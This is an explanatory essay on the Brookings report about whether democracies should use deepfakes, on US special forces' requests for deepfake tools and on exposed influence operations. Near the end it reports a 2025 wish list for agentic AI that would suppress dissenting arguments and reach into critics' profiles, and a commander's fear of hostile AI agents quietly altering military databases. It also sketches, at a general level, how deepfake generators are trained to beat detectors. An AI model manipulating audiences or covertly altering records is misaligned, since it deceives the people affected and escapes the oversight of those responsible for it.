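# Should democracies use deepfakes? The debate around Daniel Byman's Brookings report

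## What did the Brookings report say about democracies using deepfakes?

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into a news broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24. They filled the ticker with messages in President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's name, telling Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. The same day, a fake video circulated in which Zelenskyy appeared to call for surrender. According to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging service Telegram shared the video about two hours after it was created, and users of the Russian social network VKontakte spread it further.

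The video fooled few Ukrainians. Zelenskyy quickly posted a denial, viewers mocked the poor picture and sound, and Facebook's owner Meta took the video down. Ukraine's Land Forces had warned the public on 2 March to expect a fake of this kind. In *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war*, Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022) report that Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness attributed the video's failure to both the weak workmanship and the advance warning. They also report a second fake from the same day, apparently a retaliation, in which Vladimir Putin announced Russia's surrender. One copy of the Putin video drew more than 50,000 views on Twitter.

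Both videos were deepfakes. A deepfake is realistic video, audio, imagery or text, made with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a person saying or doing something they did not, or shows an invented person or event. The Zelenskyy video also fits the usual description of an influence operation, an organised effort by a state or group to change what a foreign audience believes or does. Such operations are far older than AI. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB spread the false story that the US government had invented the AIDS virus, and many people believed it.

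Deepfakes can do damage even when nobody believes them. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. The Buffett Institute's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2023) gives an example of the deepfake defence from Malaysia, where a video spread in June 2019 that appeared to show a government minister having sex with an aide. The aide said the video was real, but the minister and his allies called it a deepfake. Whether or not they were right, that defence would have sounded far-fetched a few years earlier.

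Ten months after the Zelenskyy video, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a policy paper by four researchers (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023). The paper opens with the video, which it dates to 2 March, the day of the Ukrainian warning, and calls the first high-profile use of a deepfake in an armed conflict. Most writing on deepfakes had asked how democracies could defend themselves. The paper also asks when, if ever, a democratic government should make deepfakes of its own.

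The paper has four authors, though readers often attribute it to Daniel Byman alone. Byman was a professor at Georgetown University and a senior fellow at Brookings, and Chris Meserole directed research for the Brookings initiative on AI and emerging technology. V.S. Subrahmanian, who heads the Northwestern Security and AI Lab (NSAIL), and his doctoral student Chongyang Gao were computer scientists at Northwestern University. The emphasis on Byman began early. Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian (2023) discussed the subject in *The Deepfake Dangers Ahead*, published in The Wall Street Journal that February, and a page at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Byman had studied, presented the essay as his, written "with" the other two. Brookings attributes the conclusions of its publications solely to their authors, so the paper's position is not the institution's own.

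### Propaganda and intelligence operations

The Brookings report is firmest about public messaging. It says democratic officials should be reluctant to use deepfakes in a public information operation, and should refrain even when an adversary is already doing so. It reasons that in wartime, people contest basic facts and a government most needs its own public to believe it. If officials botch the manipulation of one news story, they may discredit what the government says about hundreds of others. The report adds that "fighting fire with fire will burn democratic societies far more" than their adversaries, because citizens of democracies are used to better information and their political systems depend on it. This argument is plausible, but the report cites no study that measures the difference.

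They get more specific by way of a catalogue of eight things a state might do with deepfakes in a conflict. Three of these they single out as uses that democratic governments should not exploit:

- **Dividing allies**, for example with a video of a leader sneering at an ally's casualties.
- **Undermining popular support**, for example with invented footage of an army looting the people it claims to defend.
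- **Polarising societies**, for example with a fake of white police officers shouting racial slurs as they shoot unarmed Black men.

The report gives no separate verdict on the other five uses: legitimising wars and uprisings, falsifying orders, sowing confusion, dividing an enemy's ranks and discrediting leaders. But it says that "many" of the eight are off limits, "especially" the three above, so the lack of a verdict on a use should not be read as approval.

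The report also describes two deepfakes that might serve "to protect the international order". In one, a Russian general orders his troops to withdraw from a besieged Ukrainian city, which lets humanitarian relief in. In the other, a terrorist leader criticises his rivals and so splits the movement. The first resembles the Zelenskyy deepfake with the sides reversed. A fake order has to reach enemy soldiers, and a video that reaches thousands of soldiers will soon reach journalists and the public at home as well. The report does not explain how a government would keep a battlefield deception from turning into the public propaganda the authors reject.

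The report gives softer advice on intelligence operations, where democratic governments should be "wary" of creating and deploying deepfakes "despite their advantages". This leaves room for a government to decide that a particular target is worth the risk.

### Why they expected democracies to use deepfakes anyway

Byman and colleagues thought some democracies would use deepfakes, since governments had accepted comparable risks before and the technology was already easy to obtain.

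There was plenty of precedent for forgery. During the Cold War, US intelligence sent letters in the name of the East German trade ministry to its customers around the world, telling them that the country could take no more orders. The East Germans did not know who had received a letter, so they had to write to every customer to deny it. The report used the hunt for Osama bin Laden as an example of a government's willingness to put public trust at risk. The United States reportedly used a house-by-house vaccination programme in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad to check whether he lived there. According to the report, a government willing to exploit a vaccination drive for a high-value target might also accept the ethical risks of deepfakes.

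The authors call the CIA's fake vaccination campaign a polio programme, but the vaccine was for hepatitis B, as Brumfiel reported for the journal Nature when The Guardian broke the story in July 2011. The campaign was meant to collect DNA from one of bin Laden's children. The CIA would not comment at the time, and the attempt apparently failed, according to Scientific American's *How the CIA’s Fake Vaccination Campaign Endangers Us All*.

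The ruse did considerable harm. After the public learned of it, the Taliban used the news in a campaign against vaccines and vaccinators. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children of different ages across Pakistani districts, before and after the disclosure. In districts with strong support for Islamist parties, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts where that support was weak.

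Byman and colleagues briefly acknowledge the damage to trust but leave out what the US government did next. Summers and Morrison's *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign* recounts that a dozen deans of American public health schools protested to President Obama in January 2013. That August the CIA's director, John Brennan, barred the agency from any operational use of vaccination programmes, and the White House told the deans about the ban in May 2014. A CIA spokesperson's email on *CIA Vaccinations* (2014) pointed out that militants in Pakistan had been attacking aid workers for years before the raid on bin Laden, so the ruse did not cause all of the later violence.

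The comparison is a reasonably good guide to how governments behave, since officials under pressure to find bin Laden risked the trust of millions. But it doesn't show that they were right to take that risk. The operation seems to have missed its aim, children went unvaccinated, and the government gave up the tactic. These results count against using the case to justify deepfakes, and anyone who does so mistakes the report's prediction for an endorsement. The case also supports the report's call for wider discussion beforehand, since the deans' protest came some twenty months after the raid.

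The other ground was a system called TREAD (Terrorism Reduction with Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes), which Gao, Subrahmanian and the undergraduate Alex Feng had built. Its best-known video shows Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, a dead leader of the Islamic State, speaking words taken from a real video of the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad. The operator gives TREAD 15 to 20 minutes of video of a "trainer", the person who supplies the words and movements, along with a recording of the target's voice and a good photograph of the target's face. Over several hours, TREAD learns to map the trainer's lips, eyelids and facial muscles onto the photograph. The trainer can then record anything, and the software turns it into a video of the target saying the same thing in the target's own voice.

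TREAD relied on generative adversarial networks, then the usual method for making video deepfakes. One program, the generator, produces fakes, and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real examples. The generator improves as its fakes are caught, and training continues until neither program improves further. The authors have little long-term confidence in detection software because a forger can use a new detector as the discriminator and train the generator until its fakes go undetected.

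The team built TREAD from free, open-source code. The authors estimated that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning could build something similar on hardware costing perhaps no more than $10,000, and that almost any country's intelligence service could do so easily. Northwestern Engineering's *Deepfake Challenges ‘Will Only Grow’* (2023) reported that the al-Adnani video took a matter of hours to make.

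NSAIL's *Terrorism Reduction with AI Deepfakes* (2022) cites the lab's earlier finding that Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, carries out almost no attacks while its members are quarrelling, and suggests that a security agency might therefore fake videos of members criticising one another. This is very close to the Brookings paper's example of a terrorist leader. Yet the lab advised governments to use deepfakes sparingly, even for valid counter-terrorism purposes. Two of the Brookings paper's four authors had thus built a tool for the kind of operation that their paper tells democracies to be wary of, which may help to explain why they never proposed a ban.

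TREAD is now outdated. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven current video generators to make 2,420 fake clips of people speaking to a camera, an interviewer or a press room. These generators need only a written description or, in some cases, a single starting image. The fastest of the open models took about three minutes per clip on one data-centre processor. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly technical students, then judged five-second clips without sound. They caught 52.6% of the fakes, little better than chance. With one generator they caught only 25.2%, about the rate at which they wrongly called genuine clips fake, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. The best of nine automatic detectors scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, although retraining one of the nine on newer fakes improved its results considerably.

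Convincing audio is also fairly easy to produce. In one experiment, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to spot than audio alone. Consumer hardware can now clone voices in real time and animate a face from very little material, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

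The liar's dividend has probably grown too. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people a mix of real and AI-made clips. The viewers recognised only 43% of the videos generated from text as fake, and they judged 36% of the real footage to be AI-made. People who already doubt a third of the real videos they see will be easier to persuade that an embarrassing one is fake.

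### What they predicted, permitted and recommended

Byman and colleagues thought democracies would be tempted to use deepfakes, so they wanted rules in place first. They proposed an international agreement or code of conduct on governments' use of deepfakes, perhaps under the United Nations. They suggested that even states already using the technology might accept limits on fakes that could disrupt industry or health care. They cited the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime as a precedent, though they called it "flawed and imperfect". They also proposed a Deepfakes Equities Process for the United States, in which the agencies concerned would weigh the use of a particular deepfake together, much as they already do when deciding whether to disclose a newly found software flaw.

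The paper's exact wording began to matter in March 2023, when the press reported that US Special Operations Command was seeking deepfake technology. Predictions, permissions and recommendations appear close together in the paper, so it is easy to misquote one as another.

The Brookings report predicts that security and intelligence officials in general "will inevitably use" deepfakes. Its predictions about democracies are weaker. It says that "some" are likely to deploy deepfakes and that democratic governments "will almost certainly consider" doing so. None of these statements expresses approval.

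It is hard to find a passage in the report that explicitly permits democracies to use deepfakes. The examples of the Russian general and the terrorist leader appear in a list of what "might" happen, several pages before the advice to governments. The report's permission is implicit and conditional. Its process for deciding when the benefits outweigh the risks makes sense only if they sometimes do, so it is also a mistake to read the report as a blanket prohibition.

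The authors recommend that democracies refrain from deepfake propaganda, be wary of using deepfakes in intelligence work and set up rules. They are inconsistent about the review, writing in the introduction that the US government "should establish" it, but in the summary and closing pages that the government "should consider" doing so.

Within months, Northwestern's publicity made some of the report's distinctions less clear. Northwestern Engineering wrote that if the United States or its allies wanted to "fight fire with fire", they would first have to agree on policies. The report uses that phrase for what democracies should not do, but Northwestern Engineering presented it as something they may do once they have agreed on policies. The Buffett Institute, which helps to run Subrahmanian's lab, described the code of conduct and the Deepfakes Equities Process as a single proposal. They are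 separate proposals, since the code would bind many governments to shared limits, while the process would let the US government decide each case itself.

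## What did US Special Operations Command want, and how did the report enter the story?

The Brookings report attracted only modest coverage in January 2023, and outlets emphasized different parts of it. The trade site Biometric Update, in *Deepfake protocols for world leaders needed now*, focused on the equities process. It said leaders considering a deepfake attack should borrow this procedure from cyber operations, and added that the report "does not advise against ever using deepfakes with an adversary". That is true, but the article left out the report's advice against deepfake propaganda, and so made the report look more permissive than it is.

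Digital Journal's *Rise in deepfakes will cause new security concerns* focused more on the technology. It described the TREAD video of al-Adnani, stressed how easily the researchers had made it, and presented the code of conduct as a key recommendation without mentioning the equities process. Its writer probably worked from the university's publicity, since the article and Northwestern Engineering make the same mistake in quoting the report, changing the "rapid improvement" of deepfakes to "rapid movement".

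US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) had published a request for deepfake technology about three months before the report came out. The report predicted that democratic governments would consider deepfakes, but neither it nor the two articles mentioned that SOCOM was already looking for the technology.

### The SOCOM document

SOCOM oversees the special forces of all the US services and coordinates the military's internet-based information operations. In 2020 it published a list of technologies it hoped to acquire and invited companies, universities and laboratories to send in ideas. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces a later version, an unclassified 23-page document dated 15 February 2023. Most of it has nothing to do with propaganda; SOCOM also wanted colour night vision, sensors that could identify a person from a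 kilometre away, and foldable electric motorcycles.

The deepfake request appears in a section on weapons and other "effects", next to directed energy and cyber attack. It falls under Military Information Support Operations (MISO), the military's name for its messaging to foreign audiences, which it used to call psychological operations. SOCOM added the MISO entry in October 2022, according to The Intercept. The entry seeks technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns", and makes three requests:

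- a tool that collects material from social media and local news, to help the military write its messages;
- "a next generation of 'deep fake' or other similar technology", for producing messages and running influence operations "via non-traditional channels";
- a way to take over internet-connected devices and gather data from local people, to find out which messages they might accept.

All three requests apply to "relevant peer/near peer environments". In military jargon, a peer is a rival of roughly equal strength, which for the United States usually means China or Russia. The phrase narrows the requests somewhat, but it doesn't limit deepfakes to wartime or to enemy soldiers. The request about devices refers to the "local populace", so SOCOM also had civilian audiences in mind.

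The document is good evidence of what SOCOM wanted, but much weaker evidence of what it had or did. Companies first sent in a one-page summary. If SOCOM liked it, it asked for a paper of up to five pages, after which it might invite a full proposal. It was looking for early-stage work, from speculative concepts to prototypes demonstrated in realistic conditions. Projects were supposed to cost between $3 million and $15 million and take two to five years. SOCOM planned to review that year's submissions from June to August 2023, so a project on the normal schedule would have produced a finished prototype no earlier than the middle of 2025. SOCOM also warned that other priorities might prevent it from making any awards.

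The phrase "next generation" is weak evidence that SOCOM already had an earlier generation of deepfakes, because it appears throughout the document, including in the headings for surveillance and mobility. Nor would the absence of a contract prove that SOCOM lacked the ability to make deepfakes. The Brookings report estimates that the hardware for a system like TREAD would cost a small fraction of the cheapest project SOCOM had in mind.

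### The Intercept's story

The request became news on 6 March 2023, when Sam Biddle reported on it in The Intercept, in an article titled *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops*. Biddle called it a "nearly unprecedented instance" of a government openly signalling that it wanted to use deepfakes offensively. SOCOM did not respond to his request for comment.

His main charge was hypocrisy. American officials had spent years warning that deepfakes could destabilise democratic societies. In 2019 Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner urged 11 internet companies to write policies for detecting and removing them. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to assess the threat from foreign deepfakes, and the military's research agency spent tens of millions of dollars on detection. SOCOM itself had looked for technology to detect online campaigns that used deepfakes.

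Armies routinely develop both a weapon and a defence against it, so spending money on deepfake detection is compatible with wanting deepfakes. The charge is stronger against the public warnings, because many of them treated the deception itself as the danger. The article overstates its evidence when it opens by saying that SOCOM "is gearing up to conduct" deepfake campaigns, since the document shows only that SOCOM was inviting ideas for the tools. Biddle also quotes from all three MISO requests, but each time ends the quotation before the words about peer and near-peer environments.

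Other outlets soon picked up the story. Marcus repeated Biddle's findings in The Independent's *US special forces may use deepfake technology for psy-ops, report says* and contacted SOCOM for comment. The "report" in that headline is The Intercept's article, not the Brookings paper. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Special Forces Plan To Utilize ‘Deep Fake’ Technology In ‘Influence’ Ops* and The Decoder's *Deepfakes to be used by US military for propaganda* restored the missing words about peer environments. TheBlaze's *US Special Forces to use 'deep fake' disinformation propaganda to 'influence operations'* misread "influence" as a verb, making it appear that SOCOM's aim was to influence operations.

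On 16 March, Waite (2023) covered the story in *‘Digital wildfire’* for Dazed, a British culture magazine. He also called the US position hypocritical, and contrasted it with a 2021 FBI warning about "malicious actors" who would use synthetic media. Sam Gregory of Witness told him that SOCOM was sending the public the wrong message.

### How the report came into it

The report entered the story through Chris Meserole of Brookings, one of its authors. Biddle quoted him in The Intercept, and The Independent and TheBlaze took his comments from there, so readers of all three encountered part of the report's argument. None of the three named the report, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, The Decoder and Dazed did not mention Brookings at all.

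Meserole told The Intercept that "when it comes to disinformation, the Pentagon should not be fighting fire with fire". He said deepfakes cast doubt on all content, real or synthetic, and so erode the foundation of democracy. He added that any use of deepfakes in "targeted military and intelligence operations" would have to be "subject to review and oversight".

Both of Meserole's comments follow the report closely, although he may seem to reject deepfakes in the first and negotiate over them in the second. Byman and colleagues apply the phrase about fire only to deepfake propaganda, and Meserole's second comment summarizes the review they propose for targeted operations.

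The follow-up stories did not preserve this distinction. The Independent printed the comment about fire but left out the one about targeted operations, so its readers saw only the prohibition. TheBlaze mentioned both, but described Meserole as calling for oversight of the Defense Department's efforts in general. Its readers could conclude that he would accept deepfake propaganda with oversight, which is the opposite of his position.

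SOCOM's request does not fit clearly on either side of the report's distinction between uses of deepfakes. "Disinformation campaigns" sound like the propaganda that the report tells democracies to avoid, while "digital deception" at "the tactical edge" could mean a trick played on one enemy unit. The same software could do both. Because the distinction concerns how a government uses a deepfake, it offers little help to an official deciding whether to buy the technology.

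Later in 2023, Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who taught at the Naval War College, cited the Brookings report directly in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He answered Biddle's charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that the SOCOM document was publicly available and that the command often tries out new technology for the rest of the military. He agreed with the report that governments should not take the decision to use deepfakes lightly. He also quoted its call for a "broad-based, deliberative process", but not its warning about propaganda, although he reached a similar view of deepfakes outside armed conflict.

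In May 2023, Byman, Gao and colleagues wrote in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* that the US government "has already considered" using deepfakes for information operations, which the SOCOM document supports. But in March 2024, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian incorrectly attributed the news to "leaked documents" from February 2023 in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS.

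SOCOM had published the document to attract bidders, so it was not a leak. The Intercept's story appeared in March. The February date may come from the version that The Intercept posted, which SOCOM had dated 15 February. The word "leaked" matters more than the month, because it suggests that a journalist had exposed a secret programme. SOCOM had asked for deepfakes openly, in a document that also used the word "disinformation" for SOCOM's own campaigns. An article in Lawfare says more carefully that SOCOM "reportedly was considering" deepfakes for its information operations.

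### What SOCOM asked for next

SOCOM's interest continued after the publicity. *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (The Intercept, October 2024) described a new 76-page wish list from Joint Special Operations Command, which carries out the most secret special forces missions. The command wanted invented internet users who would each look like a unique, recognisable human being. Each would need several facial expressions and photographs good enough for a government identity card. The command also wanted "selfie" videos, with matching false backgrounds and sound, that social media companies' algorithms could not detect.

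The 2024 request was more detailed than the earlier one and had a different stated purpose. Special forces would use the invented people "to gather information from public online forums". That is closer to intelligence work than to propaganda, and for such uses the Brookings report advises wariness rather than abstention. But the list did not explain how the invented users would gather the information, and convincing ones could just as easily post messages.

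This time The Intercept quoted Daniel Byman, again without naming the report. He saw a tension between much of the US government, which needs the public to believe that it tells the truth, and the parts whose job is to deceive people. He thought there was a "legitimate concern" that the country would look hypocritical, and he worried that some Americans would become more suspicious of what their government told them.

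By August 2025 SOCOM wanted to automate much of the work. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* reported on another wish list, which still included offensive deepfakes and added "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. These systems would read online discussion, reply to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments". They would also gain access to the profiles and networks of people who tried to discredit American messages, and write messages aimed at those people. SOCOM also wanted computer models of entire societies so that it could test campaigns in advance.

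The 2025 story also included an official statement, which Biddle had not obtained in 2023. SOCOM's spokesperson Dan Lessard acknowledged that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that Pentagon rules required human oversight and decision-making, that SOCOM's online messaging complied with US law and policy, and that it did not target the American public. His quoted remarks do not mention deepfakes. His point about human oversight and decision-making is also hard to reconcile with the wish list's reason for automation, that online discussion moves too fast for military personnel to keep up with. If software has to answer in real time, it is unclear when a person would make the decision.

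SOCOM's leaders were interested in such tools before the deepfake request. General Richard Clarke, then its commander, told an industry conference that the command would need AI "specifically for information operations", according to The Cipher Brief. The Intercept dates the remarks to 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition*, published in November 2025 by the command's own Joint Special Operations University, argues that special forces must build "deepfake counter-messaging" into their doctrine. This recommendation is not an order, and the phrase could mean either answering an enemy's deepfakes or using deepfakes to answer an enemy.

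In August 2026 a later commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned about enemies using AI deception against US forces, as Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* for the defence news site Defense One. Bradley said that AI hoaxes had already targeted his staff, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story. He was also concerned that hostile AI agents might get into military databases and quietly alter the information in them. He was describing much the same kind of deception that his command had been asking industry to supply since 2022, though a commander can consistently want a weapon and fear its use by an enemy.

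### Signs of a contract or of actual use

No SOCOM contract for deepfakes has come to light, nor has any confirmed case of SOCOM using them. In 2023 George Johnston filed a Freedom of Information Act request for SOCOM's records on deepfakes in combat. SOCOM closed the request because it was already processing another for the same records, according to its reply, published in *Deepfake Technology* (Johnston, 2023). The published exchange includes none of the requested records.

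The evidence is better for simpler uses elsewhere in the military. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed well over 100 accounts that researchers linked to the Pentagon, some of which had AI-generated profile photographs. The Intercept attributes the network to US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East and Central Asia. The AI-generated photographs were deepfakes in the broad sense, so the US military seems to have used basic deepfakes before SOCOM asked for better ones. The accounts attracted almost no audience, and the embarrassment led the Pentagon to review its secret online operations.

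The closest thing to a later example is an AI-generated newsreader. The Intercept (2026) reported in April on two news sites, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, whose "About" pages disclose US government funding in the same words as older Central Command sites. At least one had used the newsreader on Instagram. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, traced five more sites in the same network and linked them to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a programme of foreign-language news sites that SOCOM launched around 2008. The contractor that ran the original programme was paying to advertise all seven sites.

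DiResta cautions that the advertising connects the sites to a military contractor but doesn't show who in the Pentagon commissioned or controlled them. The network apparently relied on paid advertisements rather than fake users, and its accounts on X collected more than 67 million views. Most of the articles she checked from one site, aimed at Latin America, described real events, but with a heavy slant against China. An invented newsreader on a site like these is very different from a forged video of a Russian general, but it is still public messaging, the area where the Brookings report most firmly advised democracies not to rely on deepfakes.

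## Would using deepfakes cost democracies their credibility?

The main objection to deepfakes is that democracies that use them would lose credibility. The argument has five steps. Someone would probably expose the deepfake. People would then be slower to believe the government when it tells the truth. Their doubts would spread to unrelated matters, such as health advice and evidence of atrocities. Democracies would suffer more from this than autocracies, and the damage would outweigh whatever the deepfake achieved.

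In *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) make the fullest version of this argument. They advise democracies to "largely avoid" deepfakes because a lie told today can discredit true statements later, but they leave room for exceptions. Daniel Linna teaches law at Northwestern, and the other two co-wrote the Brookings report.

### What the critics want

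Most of the outside critics were reacting to SOCOM's request and did not mention the Brookings report. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, took the hardest line in *U.S. Government Should Reject Deepfakes in Foreign Affairs*, a letter to the secretaries of defense and state in spring 2023. The group's president, Robert Weissman, asked the government to withdraw SOCOM's document and reissue it without the deepfakes, end every programme for using deepfakes in foreign influence work, and promise publicly not to use them against adversaries or allies. He also called for immediate work on a global agreement, ideally one banning all deceptive use.

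Weissman conceded that a fake order to enemy troops could swing a battle or even a war. But he objected that "there won't be unilateral use", since adversaries could turn the same technology on American society. The fake Zelenskyy surrender video, however, appeared seven months before SOCOM added deepfakes to its list, so foreign forgers weren't waiting for an American example. American restraint might make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it would not by itself protect Americans from foreign deepfakes.

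In *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?*, a Lawfare podcast discussion (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024), V.S. Subrahmanian drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry. He said that unless all adversaries agree to give up deepfakes, it "may not be a bad idea" for the US government to keep them available and use them with great caution. Part of their disagreement is over whether the United States should renounce deepfakes while it seeks an agreement, as Public Citizen wants, or keep the option until there is one, as Subrahmanian would.

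Max Rizzuto, a deepfakes researcher at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, told The Intercept that nobody can moderate deepfakes like other online content, and that they have "more in common with conversations around nuclear nonproliferation". Both problems involve keeping a dangerous capability from spreading, but nuclear nonproliferation methods offer little help with deepfakes. They rely on inspectors keeping track of uranium and enrichment plants, and inspectors can't keep track of free code like that behind TREAD. Since a treaty could not keep deepfake technology away from governments, it would have to restrict what they did with it.

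Sam Gregory of Witness told Waite he feared that SOCOM's interest would encourage private citizens to fake things too: "If the government can do it, why not us?" He also worried that the most important uses of deepfakes would be inside the authorities' own countries. Activists and journalists had told Witness that their opponents already used manipulated media to accuse them of corruption, compromise them with fake sexual images and discredit their evidence. He concluded that people should fear these tools in the hands of any military or intelligence service.

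This second objection applies even if no one exposes a deepfake, so better secrecy would not answer it. The United States partly answers it by prohibiting its military from aiming propaganda at Americans. Activists in countries without such a rule, or without courts to enforce it, have more reason to worry.

Major John Tramazzo, the Army lawyer who answered The Intercept's charge of hypocrisy, would limit deepfakes to armed conflict, he writes in his Modern War Institute article. Short of war, he thinks the risk of "information chaos" outweighs any benefit, because "credibility is currency in the world". In war, he wants the military to be able to deceive the enemy with them, for example by making a commander appear to be in several places at once.

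His line is clear, but it doesn't address the Brookings report's point that a government needs its own public's trust most in wartime. In one of his own examples, he imagines that Zelenskyy is killed but a deepfake of him keeps appearing on the news, commenting on the fighting and congratulating his soldiers. That might confuse the Russians, but it would also deceive every Ukrainian who watched.

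### Would anyone find out?

Byman and colleagues think the public "usually will" learn that a government's video was a deepfake. News organisations such as AFP have set up fact-checking teams, an agency proud of its success may leak it, and better software may later detect fakes that current software misses. On the podcast, however, Subrahmanian said that existing detectors had done poorly in his laboratory's tests, and he expected some fakes to leave even trained analysts unsure.

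Exposed operations show how governments get caught and how long it can take, but not how often it happens, because nobody can count the operations that stayed secret. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US military ran a secret campaign against Chinese vaccines and medical aid. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes at least 300 fake accounts on X that posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Elsewhere, the military told Muslims that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. Facebook's staff easily spotted the military's accounts and complained to the Pentagon in the summer of 2020, but the campaign continued into 2021 and the public did not learn of it until June 2024.

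There is little doubt that the Pentagon ran this campaign. A senior defence official acknowledged it to Reuters. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) quotes a document, released by neither government, in which the US admits that the Pentagon sent Filipinos messages "questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac". The Pentagon still denied responsibility for the posts Reuters had cited and would not say whether contractors had handled those accounts. Reuters described fake accounts, slogans and crude images, but no deepfakes.

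Deepfakes were central to a more recent operation against Iran's government. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert et al., 2025), a study by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, traced more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners. While the bombing was reportedly still going on, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of a strike on the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

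The network then told people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners. It also circulated fake BBC Persian reports and a deepfake music video in which three Iranian singers, who had all been imprisoned for supporting protests, appeared to call for an uprising.

It is much less certain who ran this network. Fittarelli and colleagues could not attribute it conclusively, but they think the operator was most likely an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. The accounts were active during Middle Eastern office hours, and the timing of the video suggests that their operators knew about the bombing in advance. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a skilled team might have made the video quickly without warning. They considered US involvement less likely but still fairly plausible.

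Researchers exposed the Evin network within four months of the bombing but did not prove who ran it. The Brookings report's claim about exposure is therefore stronger for deepfakes than for the governments that make them. Suspicion may do some harm, but a government that can still plausibly deny its role will probably lose less credibility than one that has been caught.

### Would people stop believing true statements?

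Almost no direct evidence supports the central claim that using deepfakes would cost democracies their credibility. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how people would react if their own government used deepfakes. Citizen Lab studied the Evin network's accounts and posts but did not study the network's effect on anyone's trust.

Reuters couldn't determine how many people saw the anti-vaccine posts or how many of them then refused a vaccine. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a controversy over a dengue vaccine in 2016, and many also distrusted China. The exposure angered Philippine politicians. Senator Imee Marcos, who led an inquiry, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public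 Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* asserts the loss of credibility in its title. That is a reasonable inference, but Reuters did not measure whether Filipinos' views of the United States changed.

The best experiments concern the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five of them, conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely called the story fake. Some denials claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents.

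False denials of written reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when they attacked opponents. Political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read a report with no response from the politician said they would not support them, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. False denials of videos helped in only one of four tests. Schiff and colleagues also found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

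These results support only part of the critics' argument. They show that a politician can benefit from calling a true story fake, but Schiff and colleagues did not test whether a government deepfake would make such lies more effective. To test that, researchers would have to tell some participants about an exposed government deepfake, then measure whether this made them less likely to believe that government or more likely to believe politicians who call true stories fake.

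The findings on video are also several years old. Participants still largely trusted video at the time, and the only successful lie about a video came in the latest round, when many more of them had heard of deepfakes. A politician might now find it easier to deny a genuine video.

### Would the doubt spread?

Byman and colleagues expect a government caught using a deepfake abroad to have more trouble persuading its own citizens to get vaccinated. In their example of more direct harm, the United States tries to discredit a dictator with fake footage of his forces persecuting a minority. Members of that minority living in America would fear for their relatives and might lobby the US government on the basis of its own disinformation.

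The best evidence that doubt spreads comes from the CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan, which involved no deepfakes. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination fell after the campaign was exposed. In a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report that parents also became less likely to consult formal health workers when their children were ill. Most of the harm was in districts where more people distrusted or did not follow mainstream media and relied instead on religious leaders and word of mouth.

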